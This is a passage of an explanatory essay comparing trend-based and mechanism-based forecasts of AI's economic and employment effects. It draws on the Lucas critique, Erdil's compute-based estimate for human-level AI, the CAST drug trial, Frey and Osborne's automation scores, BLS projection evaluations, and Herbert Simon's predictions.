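Here b measures how strongly firms respond to unexpected inflation. Suppose everyone expects 2% inflation and b is 0.5. In a year of 6% inflation, output will be 2% above normal, and a statistician who studies such years will find a reliable link between inflation and output. If the government then holds inflation at 6%, people come to expect 6%, the term in brackets falls to zero, and output returns to normal. The statistician measured the past correctly, but a forecast based on that link fails because the policy changed the expectations that had produced it.

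People's reactions can also make a policy more powerful. Lucas considered a tax credit for business investment that an earlier estimate had treated as permanent. Firms that expect a credit to end soon have an extra reason to invest while it lasts. Lucas calculated that credits lasting an average of one year, with an average of five years between them, would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit. In an extreme case, the effect was about 7 times as large.

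Lucas was criticizing the use of past relationships to predict the results of a new policy, not all forecasting from past data. He thought the problem mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts, which the models of the time made well, partly because forecasters kept adjusting the models after recent errors. He also remarked that a random walk probably describes shifts in production due to technological change, which is close to how Farmer and Lafond later modeled costs. Goldman Sachs's forecast that 6–7% of jobs will disappear is open to Lucas's criticism, because it assumes that firms will respond to productivity gains from AI as they responded to earlier gains.

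The econometrician David Hendry doubts that a causal model would help a forecaster much in these conditions. In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, he attributes failed forecasts to large, unanticipated shifts. He argues that unless a model matches the real process exactly, nobody can prove that causal variables will forecast better than non-causal ones. A forecaster who understands a mechanism may know what would break a pattern but not when, and a simple rule that adapts quickly after the break may forecast just as well.

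### Evidence of both kinds

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish a cause, researchers in the health sciences need both evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the outcome, usually a correlation, and evidence of a mechanism that links the two. A correlation alone may come from a third factor that affects both things, and a mechanism alone may be too weak to matter, or some other process may cancel it. Darby and Williamson's *Imaging technology and the philosophy of causality* makes the softer claim that researchers "normally" need both.

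In *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), Alex Broadbent rejects the demand for a mechanism as a bad method. He finds that some epidemiologists infer a cause only once they have identified the mechanism, while others treat the mechanism as a black box and infer causes from their data.

Neither side in the dispute over white-collar jobs meets Russo and Williamson's standard. LeCun relies on the record of earlier technologies but says little about why AI should follow it. Amodei gives four reasons why AI should not, but he has no past case of a technology causing the lasting unemployment he fears.

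### Events without precedent

For some events, nobody could have a track record. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky explains why track records work so well for students' homework. Each new assignment is similar to many earlier ones, and similar causes are probably at work each time.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with a forecast by Robin Hanson. Hanson looked at how fast brains, populations or the economy doubled in the eras that began with animal brains, human hunters, farming and industry, and projected that the next era's economy would double every one to two weeks. Yudkowsky objects that these events do not belong to a single class, so the homework experiments give no support to Hanson's method. If forced to choose a class, Yudkowsky would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggest that things will not go on roughly as before. But he does not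 trust that comparison either, because people will be able to name a past event that resembles whatever happens.

Yudkowsky once put a related question to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart continued Moore's law from the point where a $1,000 computer matches a human brain to the point where it is a billion times as powerful. Human engineers produced that trend, so it is not obvious why it should keep the same pace once far more powerful minds could do the engineering. Yudkowsky's account of the exchange appears in a critic's blog post, *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, which the post answers, makes the connection with economics explicit in a section titled "The Outside View versus the Lucas Critique".

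In comments on the homework essay, Hanson replied that the inside and outside views differ only by degree, with the inside view using longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to look at how well others had done with the abstractions Yudkowsky favored, "intelligence" and "self-improving". The request is fair because a causal concept can have a track record too. Yudkowsky prefers rough predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very rapidly. These are modest, but nobody can score them without a date.

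### Erdil's case for first principles

Erdil (2025), in the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, is more specific about when a forecaster needs a mechanism. Erdil compares extrapolating from what AI systems do now and how fast they are improving with reasoning from first principles about how hard a task is. The second method considers the resources of the human brain, the supply of training data, and the cost of telling a system whether it has succeeded.

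Erdil thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard, but he prefers reasoning from first principles for tasks that AI does very badly or not at all. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from this second group of tasks, so he thinks people who only extrapolate will greatly underestimate AI's effects.

When systems fail almost completely at a task, their scores contain little information about when they will succeed. Erdil's examples are remote work and robotics, for which he found no good tests in early 2025. Even if good tests existed, a straight line through the low scores might not reach the top for decades or centuries, but scores on earlier tests did not rise in straight lines.

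Erdil also points to past mistakes. In 2012 Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had moved toward human-level ability in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that getting there would take a century or more. Later that decade some economists saw AI as a way of making predictions cheap, because the leading systems of the time were good at prediction, but generative AI made that description too narrow. Andrew Ng's 2016 table in *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could do left out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. Erdil makes the same complaint about Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on growth, which he finds reasonable only if future AI is a better version of current language models.

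Not all of these examples support Erdil's conclusion. In the passage he quotes, Frey and Osborne made a claim about a mechanism, that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules, and they were wrong. Erdil also lists failures of extrapolation without counting failures of first-principles reasoning. His main example of first-principles reasoning is Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029, which could not yet be judged when Erdil wrote.

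### The estimate from the human brain

Erdil's own forecast begins with the brain, which is proof that a physical system of limited size can do everything a person can do. He lists four things that should be enough to build a neural network that performs any cognitive task a brain performs:

1. Computing power to run the network. Erdil puts the brain at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second.
2. Computing power to train it. A person has lived for about a billion (10⁹) seconds by the age of 30, so this is 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.
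3. A good enough training algorithm, which is the procedure by which the network learns. The brain's must be much smaller than 100 megabytes, because it has to fit in the genome. Evolution must have found it with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit that Erdil takes from thermodynamics.
4. As much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.

In March 2025 Erdil judged that developers had everything they needed for most tasks except the algorithm. The largest training runs had passed 10²⁴ operations only about two years earlier. The remaining question was how much computation it would take to find an algorithm better than the brain's.

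Erdil guessed that the search for an algorithm had already used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations. He assumed that the total needed was between the amount already used and 10⁴⁵, with every tenfold step equally likely to contain it. From 10³⁰, there are 15 such steps. If cumulative computing grows 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, the search will cover three of them, so the chance of success is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He then said the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation to train and run the system.

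Changing one input at a time gives an idea of how much each matters:

| Assumption | Steps covered / steps remaining | Chance by 2030, before halving |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil's figures, starting from 10³⁰ | 3/15 | 20% |
| People had spent only 10²⁶ | 3/19 | 16% |
| Computing grows 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold | 2/15 | 13% |
| The upper limit is 10⁴⁰ | 3/10 | 30% |

An upper limit below 10⁴⁵ is quite plausible, since that is the most computing evolution could have used and researchers search less blindly than evolution does. But the search may depend on ideas or experiments that more computing cannot provide.

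The assumption that each tenfold step is equally likely matters much more than any of these inputs. If Erdil had instead treated every amount of computing up to 10⁴⁵ as equally likely, the chance would have been about one in a trillion. That alternative would be hard to defend, because it places 90% of the probability in the last tenfold step, but the facts about the brain don't rule it out. Erdil had to decide how to spread probability over an unknown amount of effort, just as Laplace and Davidson did.

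The halving is also rough. It amounts to giving the model an even chance of being wrong and assuming that, if the model is wrong, human-level AI cannot arrive by 2030. A forecaster who instead gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by then if the model is wrong would reach an overall probability of 15%.

The estimate also relies on a track record, because the 1,000-fold growth in computing is a projection from past growth. The causal part adds a limit on how difficult the problem can be, which a series of test scores could not provide. It also leads to a prediction about which tasks AI will master first. Evolution gave people very efficient ways of seeing and moving, but not of doing science, so Erdil expects AI to have less of a disadvantage in scientific reasoning. He notes that Eloundou and colleagues concluded the opposite in 2023, treating a task's need for scientific skill as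 a reason to think language models would be less able to automate it.

### Plausible mechanisms that failed

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows the danger of trusting a mechanism because each step sounds right. Doctors feared that extra heartbeats from the ventricles after a heart attack could lead to sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, so they should have saved lives. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that the drug suppressed that patient's extra beats.

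In the final count reported by Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Deaths from arrhythmia had risen 3.6-fold in the preliminary results. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call this increase especially surprising because the patients' risk of such a death was only moderate. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer use treatments designed solely to suppress mild arrhythmias of this kind.

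The researchers stopped giving the two drugs because of the death count, in line with the black-box approach, without knowing why the drugs killed people. Russo and Williamson could reply that CAST also supports them, since their rule would not have accepted the mechanism without evidence that patients lived longer. Either way, the drugs affected the heartbeat as the mechanism implied, but the forecast about survival was wrong. A person who predicts faster economic growth because AI systems score higher on tests could make the same mistake.

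Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three causal models of the dollar's value against a random walk, which here means a forecast of no change. Apart from small gains in a few variants, the causal models did not forecast better, even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual future values of their inputs, which no real forecaster would have. All three models used money supplies, incomes and interest rates. Two also used expected inflation, and one of those two added trade balances. The forecasts started from November 1976 and looked one to twelve months ahead, with the models re-estimated each month as new data arrived.

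The table gives typical errors for twelve-month forecasts, roughly in percent. They come from a version of the test in which Meese and Rogoff used price levels in place of money supplies and, for the most part, incomes. The models differ in whether they assume prices adjust immediately or slowly.

| Dollar against | No change | Flexible prices | Slow prices | Slow prices and trade balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
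| German mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Japanese yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| British pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Average of major currencies | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The random walk did not predict well either, as Meese and Rogoff acknowledged. Engel, Mark and West, in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, argue that beating the random walk is too strict a test, because the models typically imply that exchange rates are hard to forecast. This is a good defense of the models as explanations, but it does not help anyone who needs a forecast.

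Later results are more favorable to the causal models. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, found that a standard model with added measures of global risk and liquidity tracked the dollar well from 1999 to 2023. It accounted for 25–40% of the monthly variation against seven currencies, and in later periods it outperformed the random walk in tests like those of Meese and Rogoff. Engel and Wu attribute the earlier failure to monetary policy, arguing that self-fulfilling expectations could move exchange rates before central banks committed to controlling inflation. If so, a causal account that was of little use in 1980 became useful when policy changed. A forecaster would still have to predict interest rates and global risk before using the model to predict the dollar.

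### The arithmetic of long chains

Even a good mechanism may have many steps. If a claim depends on six steps, and each has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Someone who finds every step likely can easily accept a conclusion that is probably false. This applies to multi-step arguments for an AI catastrophe as much as to promises of new cures.

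The usual reply is that an outcome may have several routes. If there are three independent routes, each with a 26% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.74³, or about 60%. But real routes tend to overlap. If all three share only their first three links, the shared part has a probability of 0.8³, or 51%, and so does the rest of each route. The probability of the outcome is then 0.51 × (1 − 0.49³), or about 45%.

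The calculation is also easy to abuse. A skeptic can split the same six links into twelve, give each 80%, and arrive at 7% without learning anything new. People may also judge each link as if the earlier ones had not happened. After five surprising steps, the sixth is often much less surprising, so it should get a higher probability than it would if judged on its own.

### Testing a mechanism

A forecaster who offers a causal story should state every link in it, including the one between the intermediate result and the outcome people care about. For the heart drugs, that was the link between fewer extra beats and fewer deaths.

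Each link also needs a number, such as a probability, a size or a speed, so that readers who doubt it can substitute their own and see how the conclusion changes. In Erdil's estimate, for example, reducing the growth in computing from 1,000-fold to 100-fold lowers the chance from 20% to 13%. Readers can't do this with the claim that some AI will "eventually" improve itself, because it contains no number.

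The forecaster should also estimate the size of offsetting effects, because just mentioning them does not change the forecast. Anyone who predicts that automation will destroy jobs should estimate how much demand will rise as prices fall, and how many displaced workers will find other work. The forecaster should also look for reactions that strengthen an effect, as in Lucas's tax credit example.

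A good mechanism also leads to a prediction that could fail early. For Erdil's 1,000-fold growth to happen by the end of the decade, cumulative computing has to grow roughly three- to fourfold every year. If it grows more slowly, people will know well before 2030 that the 20% figure was too high. The prediction should concern a link that is in doubt. Before randomizing anyone in CAST, the researchers had checked that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but that check didn't show whether the patients would live longer.

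## How forecasts of shrinking occupations turned out

Forecasts of which occupations will shrink allow a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches. In the early 2010s, two groups produced figures for nearly every US occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected employment in 2020 mainly from past trends. Frey and Osborne, whose 47% estimate Atkinson recalled in his reply to Amodei, asked which jobs computers would be able to do. Economists have since compared both sets of figures with what happened.

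### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Economists had long expected computers to replace mostly routine work, such as filing or running a production line, because programmers could write rules for it. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne argued that computers were no longer limited to routine work because, with enough data, they could learn patterns and take over non-routine tasks such as driving. They expected only three "bottlenecks" to hold automation back over the next decade or two: perceiving and handling objects in cluttered places, creativity, and social intelligence.

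Frey and Osborne turned this argument into numbers in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They chose occupations they felt confident about and gave 37 of them a 1.
2. They picked nine job characteristics to represent the bottlenecks, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The ratings came from O*NET, a US government database of occupations.
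3. They trained a statistical model to predict the 70 labels from the nine characteristics. The model then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation.
4. They called an occupation "high risk" if its probability was at least 0.7. These occupations employed 47% of US workers in 2010.

Frey and Osborne tested the model by repeatedly training it on half of the labeled occupations and having it predict the labels of the rest. Given one occupation labeled automatable and one labeled non-automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 90% of the time. But the labels were the researchers' judgments, and the test couldn't show whether those judgments were right.

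In *Behind the headline number*, the economists Coelli and Borland (2019) doubted many of the labels that a group had given occupations for Frey and Osborne's model. The group had labeled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, though their tasks include interviewing staff and designing accounting systems. Frey and Osborne had also told the group to assume that data would be available, which left out the work of gathering it. Of the 13 professional and technical occupations labeled fully automatable, 12 involve at least an average amount of gathering information. The finished model also gave higher probabilities of automation to jobs that need more dexterity, although dexterity was supposed to be a bottleneck to automation.

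The headline figure also depends on the threshold. Coelli and Borland calculated that a threshold of 0.5 would put 64% of workers at high risk, while 0.9 would put only 31% there. The method gives no reason to choose 0.7 over either of these.

### Whether it was a forecast

Many people read the 47% figure as a forecast of job losses. Osborne and Frey (2018) replied in *Automation and the future of work* that their study "wasn't even a prediction". They had estimated how many jobs were technically automatable, not how many firms would automate or how soon. They compared their figure with an estimate someone might have made in 1900, when more than 40% of the workforce was in agriculture. That share is now below 2%.

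The original paper mostly supports this reply. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to forecast" changes in the mix of occupations. But readers had some reason to take the paper as a forecast, because Frey and Osborne also called their probability scale "a rough timeline" and wrote that computers were likely to replace workers in high-probability occupations "relatively soon". They expected a first wave to replace most workers in transportation and logistics, along with most office support and production workers.

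The reply also makes the 47% hard to test, because if the figure describes only what machines could do, no employment data can refute it. Osborne and Frey do offer one piece of evidence. The experts had labeled waiters as non-automatable, but the model classified them as automatable, and Osborne and Frey consider the model proved right because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. Eatsa shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, but not that many restaurants will.

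Other researchers who started from the same 70 labels got very different totals. One group put the share of US jobs at risk at 9%, and the OECD put it at 14% across its member countries. Both estimates used survey data on individual workers, who may do different tasks under the same job title. Osborne and Frey doubt that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to explain such a gap. Coelli and Borland also doubt that varying tasks explain the 9% figure. They attribute most of the difference to the survey, which sorted workers into only 39 broad occupational groups.

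Employment data can still test a weaker claim. If automation affects employment and the scores correctly identify the exposed occupations, occupations with high scores should have grown more slowly than others.

### Employment in the "high risk" occupations

Coelli and Borland compared the scores with job growth in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the "high risk" occupations and 10.9% in the rest. The difference was in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance. The full range of scores predicted growth somewhat better than the two categories did. An occupation with a score of 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less than one with a score of 0, and the scores accounted for 2.4% of the variation in growth.

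Most of this relationship disappeared once Coelli and Borland sorted jobs by whether the work was routine and whether it was mental or manual. These four categories accounted for 8.2% of the variation on their own and 8.4% with the scores added. Routine mental work, mainly in offices and sales, grew by about 1%, while the other three categories grew by 11–12%. The scores explained little more because they largely repeated this distinction. Frey and Osborne had put 81% of workers in routine mental jobs at high risk, compared with 12% of those in non-routine mental jobs.

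The older theory, which Frey and Osborne considered out of date, predicted growth better than their scores did, but it too is about a mechanism. In their reply, Osborne and Frey recount that in 1960 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that routine jobs would decline, because computers are good at work that people can easily express as rules. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane showed that jobs heavy in routine tasks had declined since 1980. Simon gave no date, but he correctly predicted from a causal argument which kind of work would shrink. By 2013 the older theory had a track record, unlike the theory of the three bottlenecks.

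Other tests also found that high-risk jobs grew more slowly but did not disappear. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* reports that, across 21 countries, high-risk jobs grew by 6% and low-risk jobs by 18% over about a decade, and total employment rose in every country. ITIF's *Oops*, a 2022 article from a think tank critical of Frey and Osborne, reports a correlation of 0.26 between their scores and job losses from 2013 to 2021, which means the scores account for about 7% of the variation in losses. ITIF treats the 47% as a forecast of losses and calls it wrong because the US economy added 16 million jobs. That is a fair criticism of how people used the number, but Frey and Osborne never estimated total employment.

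### How the BLS projections compare

To project an occupation's size, BLS starts by estimating growth in the whole economy's population, output and labor force. It then estimates how much each industry will produce and how many workers it will need. Finally, it divides each industry's workers among occupations, using a table of each occupation's share of the industry's jobs.

*How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) illustrates the last step with an imaginary economy in which half of all workers are in manufacturing and half in services. Production workers make up half of manufacturing and none of services, so they are 25% of the workforce. If manufacturing shrinks to 20% of employment and its mix of workers stays the same, the share of production workers falls to 10%. In reality, BLS also adjusts the mix within industries.

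Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compared the BLS projections for 2010–20 with actual growth from 2010 to 2019 in 100 groups of occupations. The projections accounted for 25.6% of the variation in growth, and Frey and Osborne's scores for 18.5%. Atalay also tested two indices of how easily firms could move a job abroad, one by Alan Blinder and the other by Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer. Both rate work as harder to move if it requires face-to-face contact or must be done on site. The average of the two indices accounted for only 6.5%.

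The BLS projections and the scores together accounted for 33.9%. Adding their separate figures would give 44.1%, but the two overlap, since BLS also expected slow growth in many of the occupations that Frey and Osborne considered automatable. In Atalay's combined formula, growth in an occupation's share of the workforce over nine years is

8.7% + 0.88 × BLS projection − 16% × score

If BLS projects the same growth for two occupations, the formula predicts about 11 percentage points less growth for one with a score of 0.9 than for one with a score of 0.2. For instance, BLS expected financial clerks and supervisors of sales workers to decline at similar rates in the 2020s, but the combined formula predicts that the clerks will decline 12% faster.

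Atalay chose the formula's weights to fit the same growth figures that he then used to judge it, so the 33.9% is a best case. A fair test would apply the formula to later years. The scores on their own also need fitting, to convert probabilities of automation into growth rates. The BLS projections needed almost no fitting, because when BLS projected one percentage point more growth for one occupation than for another, the actual difference averaged about 1.08 points.

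The table shows Atalay's results beside Coelli and Borland's. The last column, calculated from each R squared, shows how much smaller the typical error is than the error from predicting average growth for every occupation.

| Test | Predictor | Variation explained | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atalay, 100 groups, 2010–19 | BLS projections | 25.6% | 14% |
| Atalay, 100 groups, 2010–19 | Frey and Osborne's scores | 18.5% | 10% |
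| Atalay, 100 groups, 2010–19 | Offshoring indices | 6.5% | 3% |
| Atalay, 100 groups, 2010–19 | BLS projections and scores | 33.9% | 19% |
| Coelli and Borland, 701 occupations, 2013–18 | Frey and Osborne's scores | 2.4% | 1% |
| Coelli and Borland, 701 occupations, 2013–18 | Routine-work categories | 8.2% | 4% |
| Coelli and Borland, 701 occupations, 2013–18 | Categories and scores | 8.4% | 4% |

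Both sources made large mistakes about individual occupations. BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7%, but it fell by almost half, consistent with the high risk score Frey and Osborne gave the occupation. Frey and Osborne also rated personal care aides as high risk, but the number of aides nearly doubled in five years.

### Why the two tests disagree

The same scores account for 18.5% of the variation in one test and 2.4% in the other. Much of the gap probably comes from the size of the occupational groups. Atalay combined detailed occupations into broader ones, and notes that every measure predicts worse at the detailed level.

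Averaging has this effect because a single occupation's growth depends on many things that no score measures, such as a change in licensing rules or a fashion for a service. Many of these influences cancel out across a group of occupations. Suppose each group contains seven occupations with the same score, and the other influences on each are independent and equally strong. If the score explains 2.4% of the variation among single occupations, it explains 2.4 / (2.4 + 97.6/7), or about 15%, of the variation among group averages. Real occupations don't fit these assumptions exactly, so this is only a rough guide to the effect of averaging.

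The difference in years does not seem to explain the gap. When Coelli and Borland repeated their test for 2010–18, which is close to Atalay's period, the scores accounted for only 1.0% of the variation. Under the same assumptions, averaging would raise that to about 7%, so something else must also contribute to the gap. One possible reason is that Coelli and Borland gave large occupations more weight, which makes their result more sensitive to a mistake about an occupation as large as personal care aides.

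The two tests also used different baselines. Atalay added the scores to the BLS projections, while Coelli and Borland added them to categories of routine work. Atalay found a correlation of 0.79 between the scores and a measure of how routine an occupation is, so the two share about 62% of their variation. The correlation between the scores and the BLS projections was only −0.31. The scores could therefore improve the BLS projections while adding almost nothing to the routine-work categories. Atalay did not test whether a measure of routine work would have improved the BLS projections just as much.

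Atalay's result supports using the scores as a rough guide to broad groups of occupations when deciding where to direct retraining money. It gives little support for judging a single job by its score, which is how many people have used Frey and Osborne's list.

### The BLS projections for 2014–24

In April 2026 BLS published an evaluation of its projections for the decade to 2024, comparing each with a naive model. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* reports that BLS had projected 149.1 million total jobs outside farming, 6.0% below the actual 158.6 million. The naive model, a straight line fitted to earlier employment, gave 137.9 million, 13.0% below the actual number.

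That comparison makes BLS look too good. According to BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, the line is fitted to the ten years before the starting year, which include the 2008 recession and the heavy job losses that followed. The growth rates in the evaluation imply that there were about 140 million jobs in 2014, so the line predicted that employment would fall over the decade. A forecast of no change would have been off by about 12%, slightly less than the line was. In construction, where the recession was especially severe, the line predicted 3.5 million jobs for 2024, but there were 8.2 million.

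BLS beat the line in 12 of 16 sectors. The exceptions were utilities, educational services, leisure and hospitality, and the federal government.

BLS compares its occupational projections with a different naive model, which assumes that every occupation keeps its share of total employment. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* adds up the gaps between projected and actual shares. Across detailed occupations, the gaps total 19.6 percentage points for BLS's projections and 21.1 for the naive model, so BLS's more elaborate method reduced the error by only 7%.

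| Projection for 2024 | BLS error | Naive error | Naive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment outside farming | 6.0% | 13.0% | Straight line |
| Construction employment | 15.6% | 57.5% | Straight line |
| Federal government employment | 21.8% | 3.1% | Straight line |
| Shares of 22 major occupational groups | 9.6 points | 11.5 points | No change in shares |
| Shares of detailed occupations | 19.6 points | 21.1 points | No change in shares |

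BLS projections were more accurate than the naive model's for 475 detailed occupations and less accurate for 345. For the major groups, their error was about 17% smaller. These improvements are similar in size to the one in Atalay's test, where an R squared of 25.6% corresponds to a 14% smaller typical error. Like Frey and Osborne's scores, BLS projections are more useful for broad groups than for single occupations.

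BLS also correctly projected whether a major group would grow or decline 86% of the time. That is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group, which would have been right 82% of the time because 18 of the 22 groups grew.

The naive model's error also measures how much the mix of occupations changed. Each job that moves from one occupation to another is counted twice, once in each occupation, so a total error of 21.1 points means that the equivalent of about 10.5% of jobs changed occupation over the decade. Some of that may reflect changes in how the government classifies occupations. Because the mix changed so little overall, a forecast of no change was hard to beat. The share of jobs in office and administrative support fell by about two percentage points, and BLS predicted only part of that decline.

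### What these comparisons can and cannot show

The BLS forecast is based only partly on track record, and Frey and Osborne's only partly on mechanism. BLS analysts adjust past patterns when they see a cause for change. In a BLS table of these adjustments, for example, they lower the share of sales managers at car dealers because they expect online sales to reduce the need for showroom staff. The evaluation does not separate the effect of such judgments from the effect of the trends, so it doesn't show which made the projections better than the naive model.

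Frey and Osborne's method is just as hard to classify. Erdil counts them among those who extrapolate from what AI can do when they write. Their bottlenecks give him some support, since computers were bad at creative and social tasks in 2013. As evidence for the social bottleneck, they pointed out that chatbots were still failing to pass for human in an annual competition. But they wrote that there was no historical data on the effects of the new technologies, so they had no past trend to extend and reasoned instead from what equipment could do in principle. They also did not always assume that future computers would resemble current ones. For example, they wrote that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable".

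The scores are best described as mechanism-based estimates of capability alone. Frey and Osborne did not estimate what automation would cost, how quickly firms would adopt it, or how much demand would grow as prices fell. Their modest results are therefore evidence against inferring job losses directly from capability, but only weak evidence about how a forecast that included all three factors would have done.

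A 2022 BLS article uses warehouses to show how an offsetting effect could reverse a prediction. If automation makes online shopping cheaper, the total number of warehouse workers can rise even though each warehouse needs fewer of them, but only as long as demand keeps growing. BLS underestimated 2024 employment in transportation and warehousing by 28%.

The same article found little sign that job losses had generally sped up in occupations that writers on automation had named as especially vulnerable, or that employment in these occupations had departed from trends dating back to 1999. But Frey and Osborne's reply to this kind of evidence is that BLS methods lag behind technology. Their 2013 paper described BLS projections as based on normal technological progress rather than breakthroughs. A method based on past trends should do well in a decade when the mix of jobs changed slowly, but its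 results for that decade cannot show how it would perform if change became much faster.

The BLS projections also cannot predict mass unemployment, because BLS assumes full employment in the final year. They are therefore not evidence against Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment. They can show which occupations BLS expects to gain or lose workers if nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

Frey and Osborne's forecast may also look more accurate with time. They wrote of "perhaps a decade or two", which runs to about 2033, and most of the tests stop before generative AI came into wide use. If employment in their high-risk occupations falls sharply in the next few years, the slow start will matter less. But that fall would not fully vindicate them if it were caused by systems that could also write and hold conversations, because they expected creative and social tasks to remain hard to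 automate.

### Tests of newer exposure scores

Since 2013, researchers have published many other measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI. Some had tasks rated by machine-learning experts or paid online workers, while others compared the text of patents with job descriptions or asked a language model what it could do. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) tested a dozen such measures against unemployment instead of employment growth. Employment growth can be a poor measure of the job losses people worry about, because an occupation can shrink without layoffs if firms do not replace people who retire, and it can grow while some of its workers lose their jobs.

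Frank and colleagues used monthly records of people receiving unemployment benefits in each US state from 2010 to 2020. They calculated the risk of unemployment for 22 broad groups of occupations:

unemployment risk = people receiving benefits / (people receiving benefits + people employed)

The individual scores predicted this risk poorly. Frey and Osborne's score accounted for 0.1% of the variation in risk, the best single score for 10.7%, and all of the scores together for 29.8%. On average, one score accounted for only about 11% of the variation in another. When Frank and colleagues added all of the scores to a model that already included workers' education and skills, the state, the year and the month, the share of variation in risk that the model explained rose from 57.4% to 75.5%.

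Frank and colleagues conclude that technology contributes to unemployment and that the scores capture different parts of its effect. The improvement is large, but with only 22 groups of occupations, a dozen scores can distinguish most groups from one another, so the combined model may partly be picking up lasting differences between, say, construction and office work. Contrary to what one would expect, some higher scores in the full model go with *lower* unemployment, including Frey and Osborne's score and one for exposure to language models. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish a cause.

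They also used every score for the whole period, regardless of when it was published, so their test was not one of forecasting in the ordinary sense. A score from 2024 helped to "predict" unemployment in 2010. Atalay's comparison is stricter in this respect because BLS made its projections in advance.

The scores are also hard to use to explain recent events, because high exposure can go with worse outcomes that AI did not cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that unemployment risk in the most exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and that rising interest rates could account for much of the change. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a study of South Korea in which more exposed occupations instead had higher employment.

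BLS now uses exposure estimates in a more limited way. Its staff use them to decide which occupations to research first, according to its August 2026 fact sheet, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. BLS still assumes that technology will progress about as fast as in the past, and it changes a projection only when it finds convincing evidence. So far, most of the changes it expects from AI are in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law.

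## Where four well-known automation predictions went right and wrong

Tests across hundreds of occupations measure how well a method does on average, but following a single case from start to finish helps explain why a forecast failed. Four of the best-known cases concern human work in general, driving, radiology and bank tellers.

### Herbert Simon on machines and jobs

Herbert Simon was a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". By 1985 no machine could do more than a small part of human work, and the website AGIRecord lists Simon's sentence among incorrect AI forecasts. Simon based this forecast of capability partly on the early success of his own programs and partly on a theory that human thinking is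 a kind of information processing that computers can reproduce. He had been too optimistic before. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) describes a lecture in which Simon and Allen Newell expected extreme changes within about ten years.

In the same book, Simon predicted that automation would not cause mass unemployment. He expected fully automated factories and offices in an economy that otherwise looked much the same. Gray (1970), a hostile review in a student newspaper, called this combination "a remarkable juxtaposition".

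Simon could hold both views because of comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is *relatively* better at it. Even if machines were better than people at everything, firms would gain most by using them where their lead was largest and leaving the rest to people. In a 1960 essay quoted by Langlois (2002) in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Simon expected people to keep work that needs flexible problem-solving, flexible use of the senses and hands, and the ability to walk over rough ground to wherever these are needed. Langlois finds that this essay has held up much better than Simon's forecasts about AI.

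Simon also had an argument about wages, which Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets out. Suppose that one dollar's worth of output takes *a* hours of labor and *b* dollars of capital, and that the interest rate is *r*. Competition makes costs equal the price:

wage × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

The wage is therefore whatever remains after paying for capital, divided by the hours worked. The table applies the formula to invented numbers.

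| Method of production | Hours of labor | Capital | Interest rate | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | $0.50 | 10% | $22.50 |
| Needs less labor | 0.01 | $0.50 | 10% | $45.00 |
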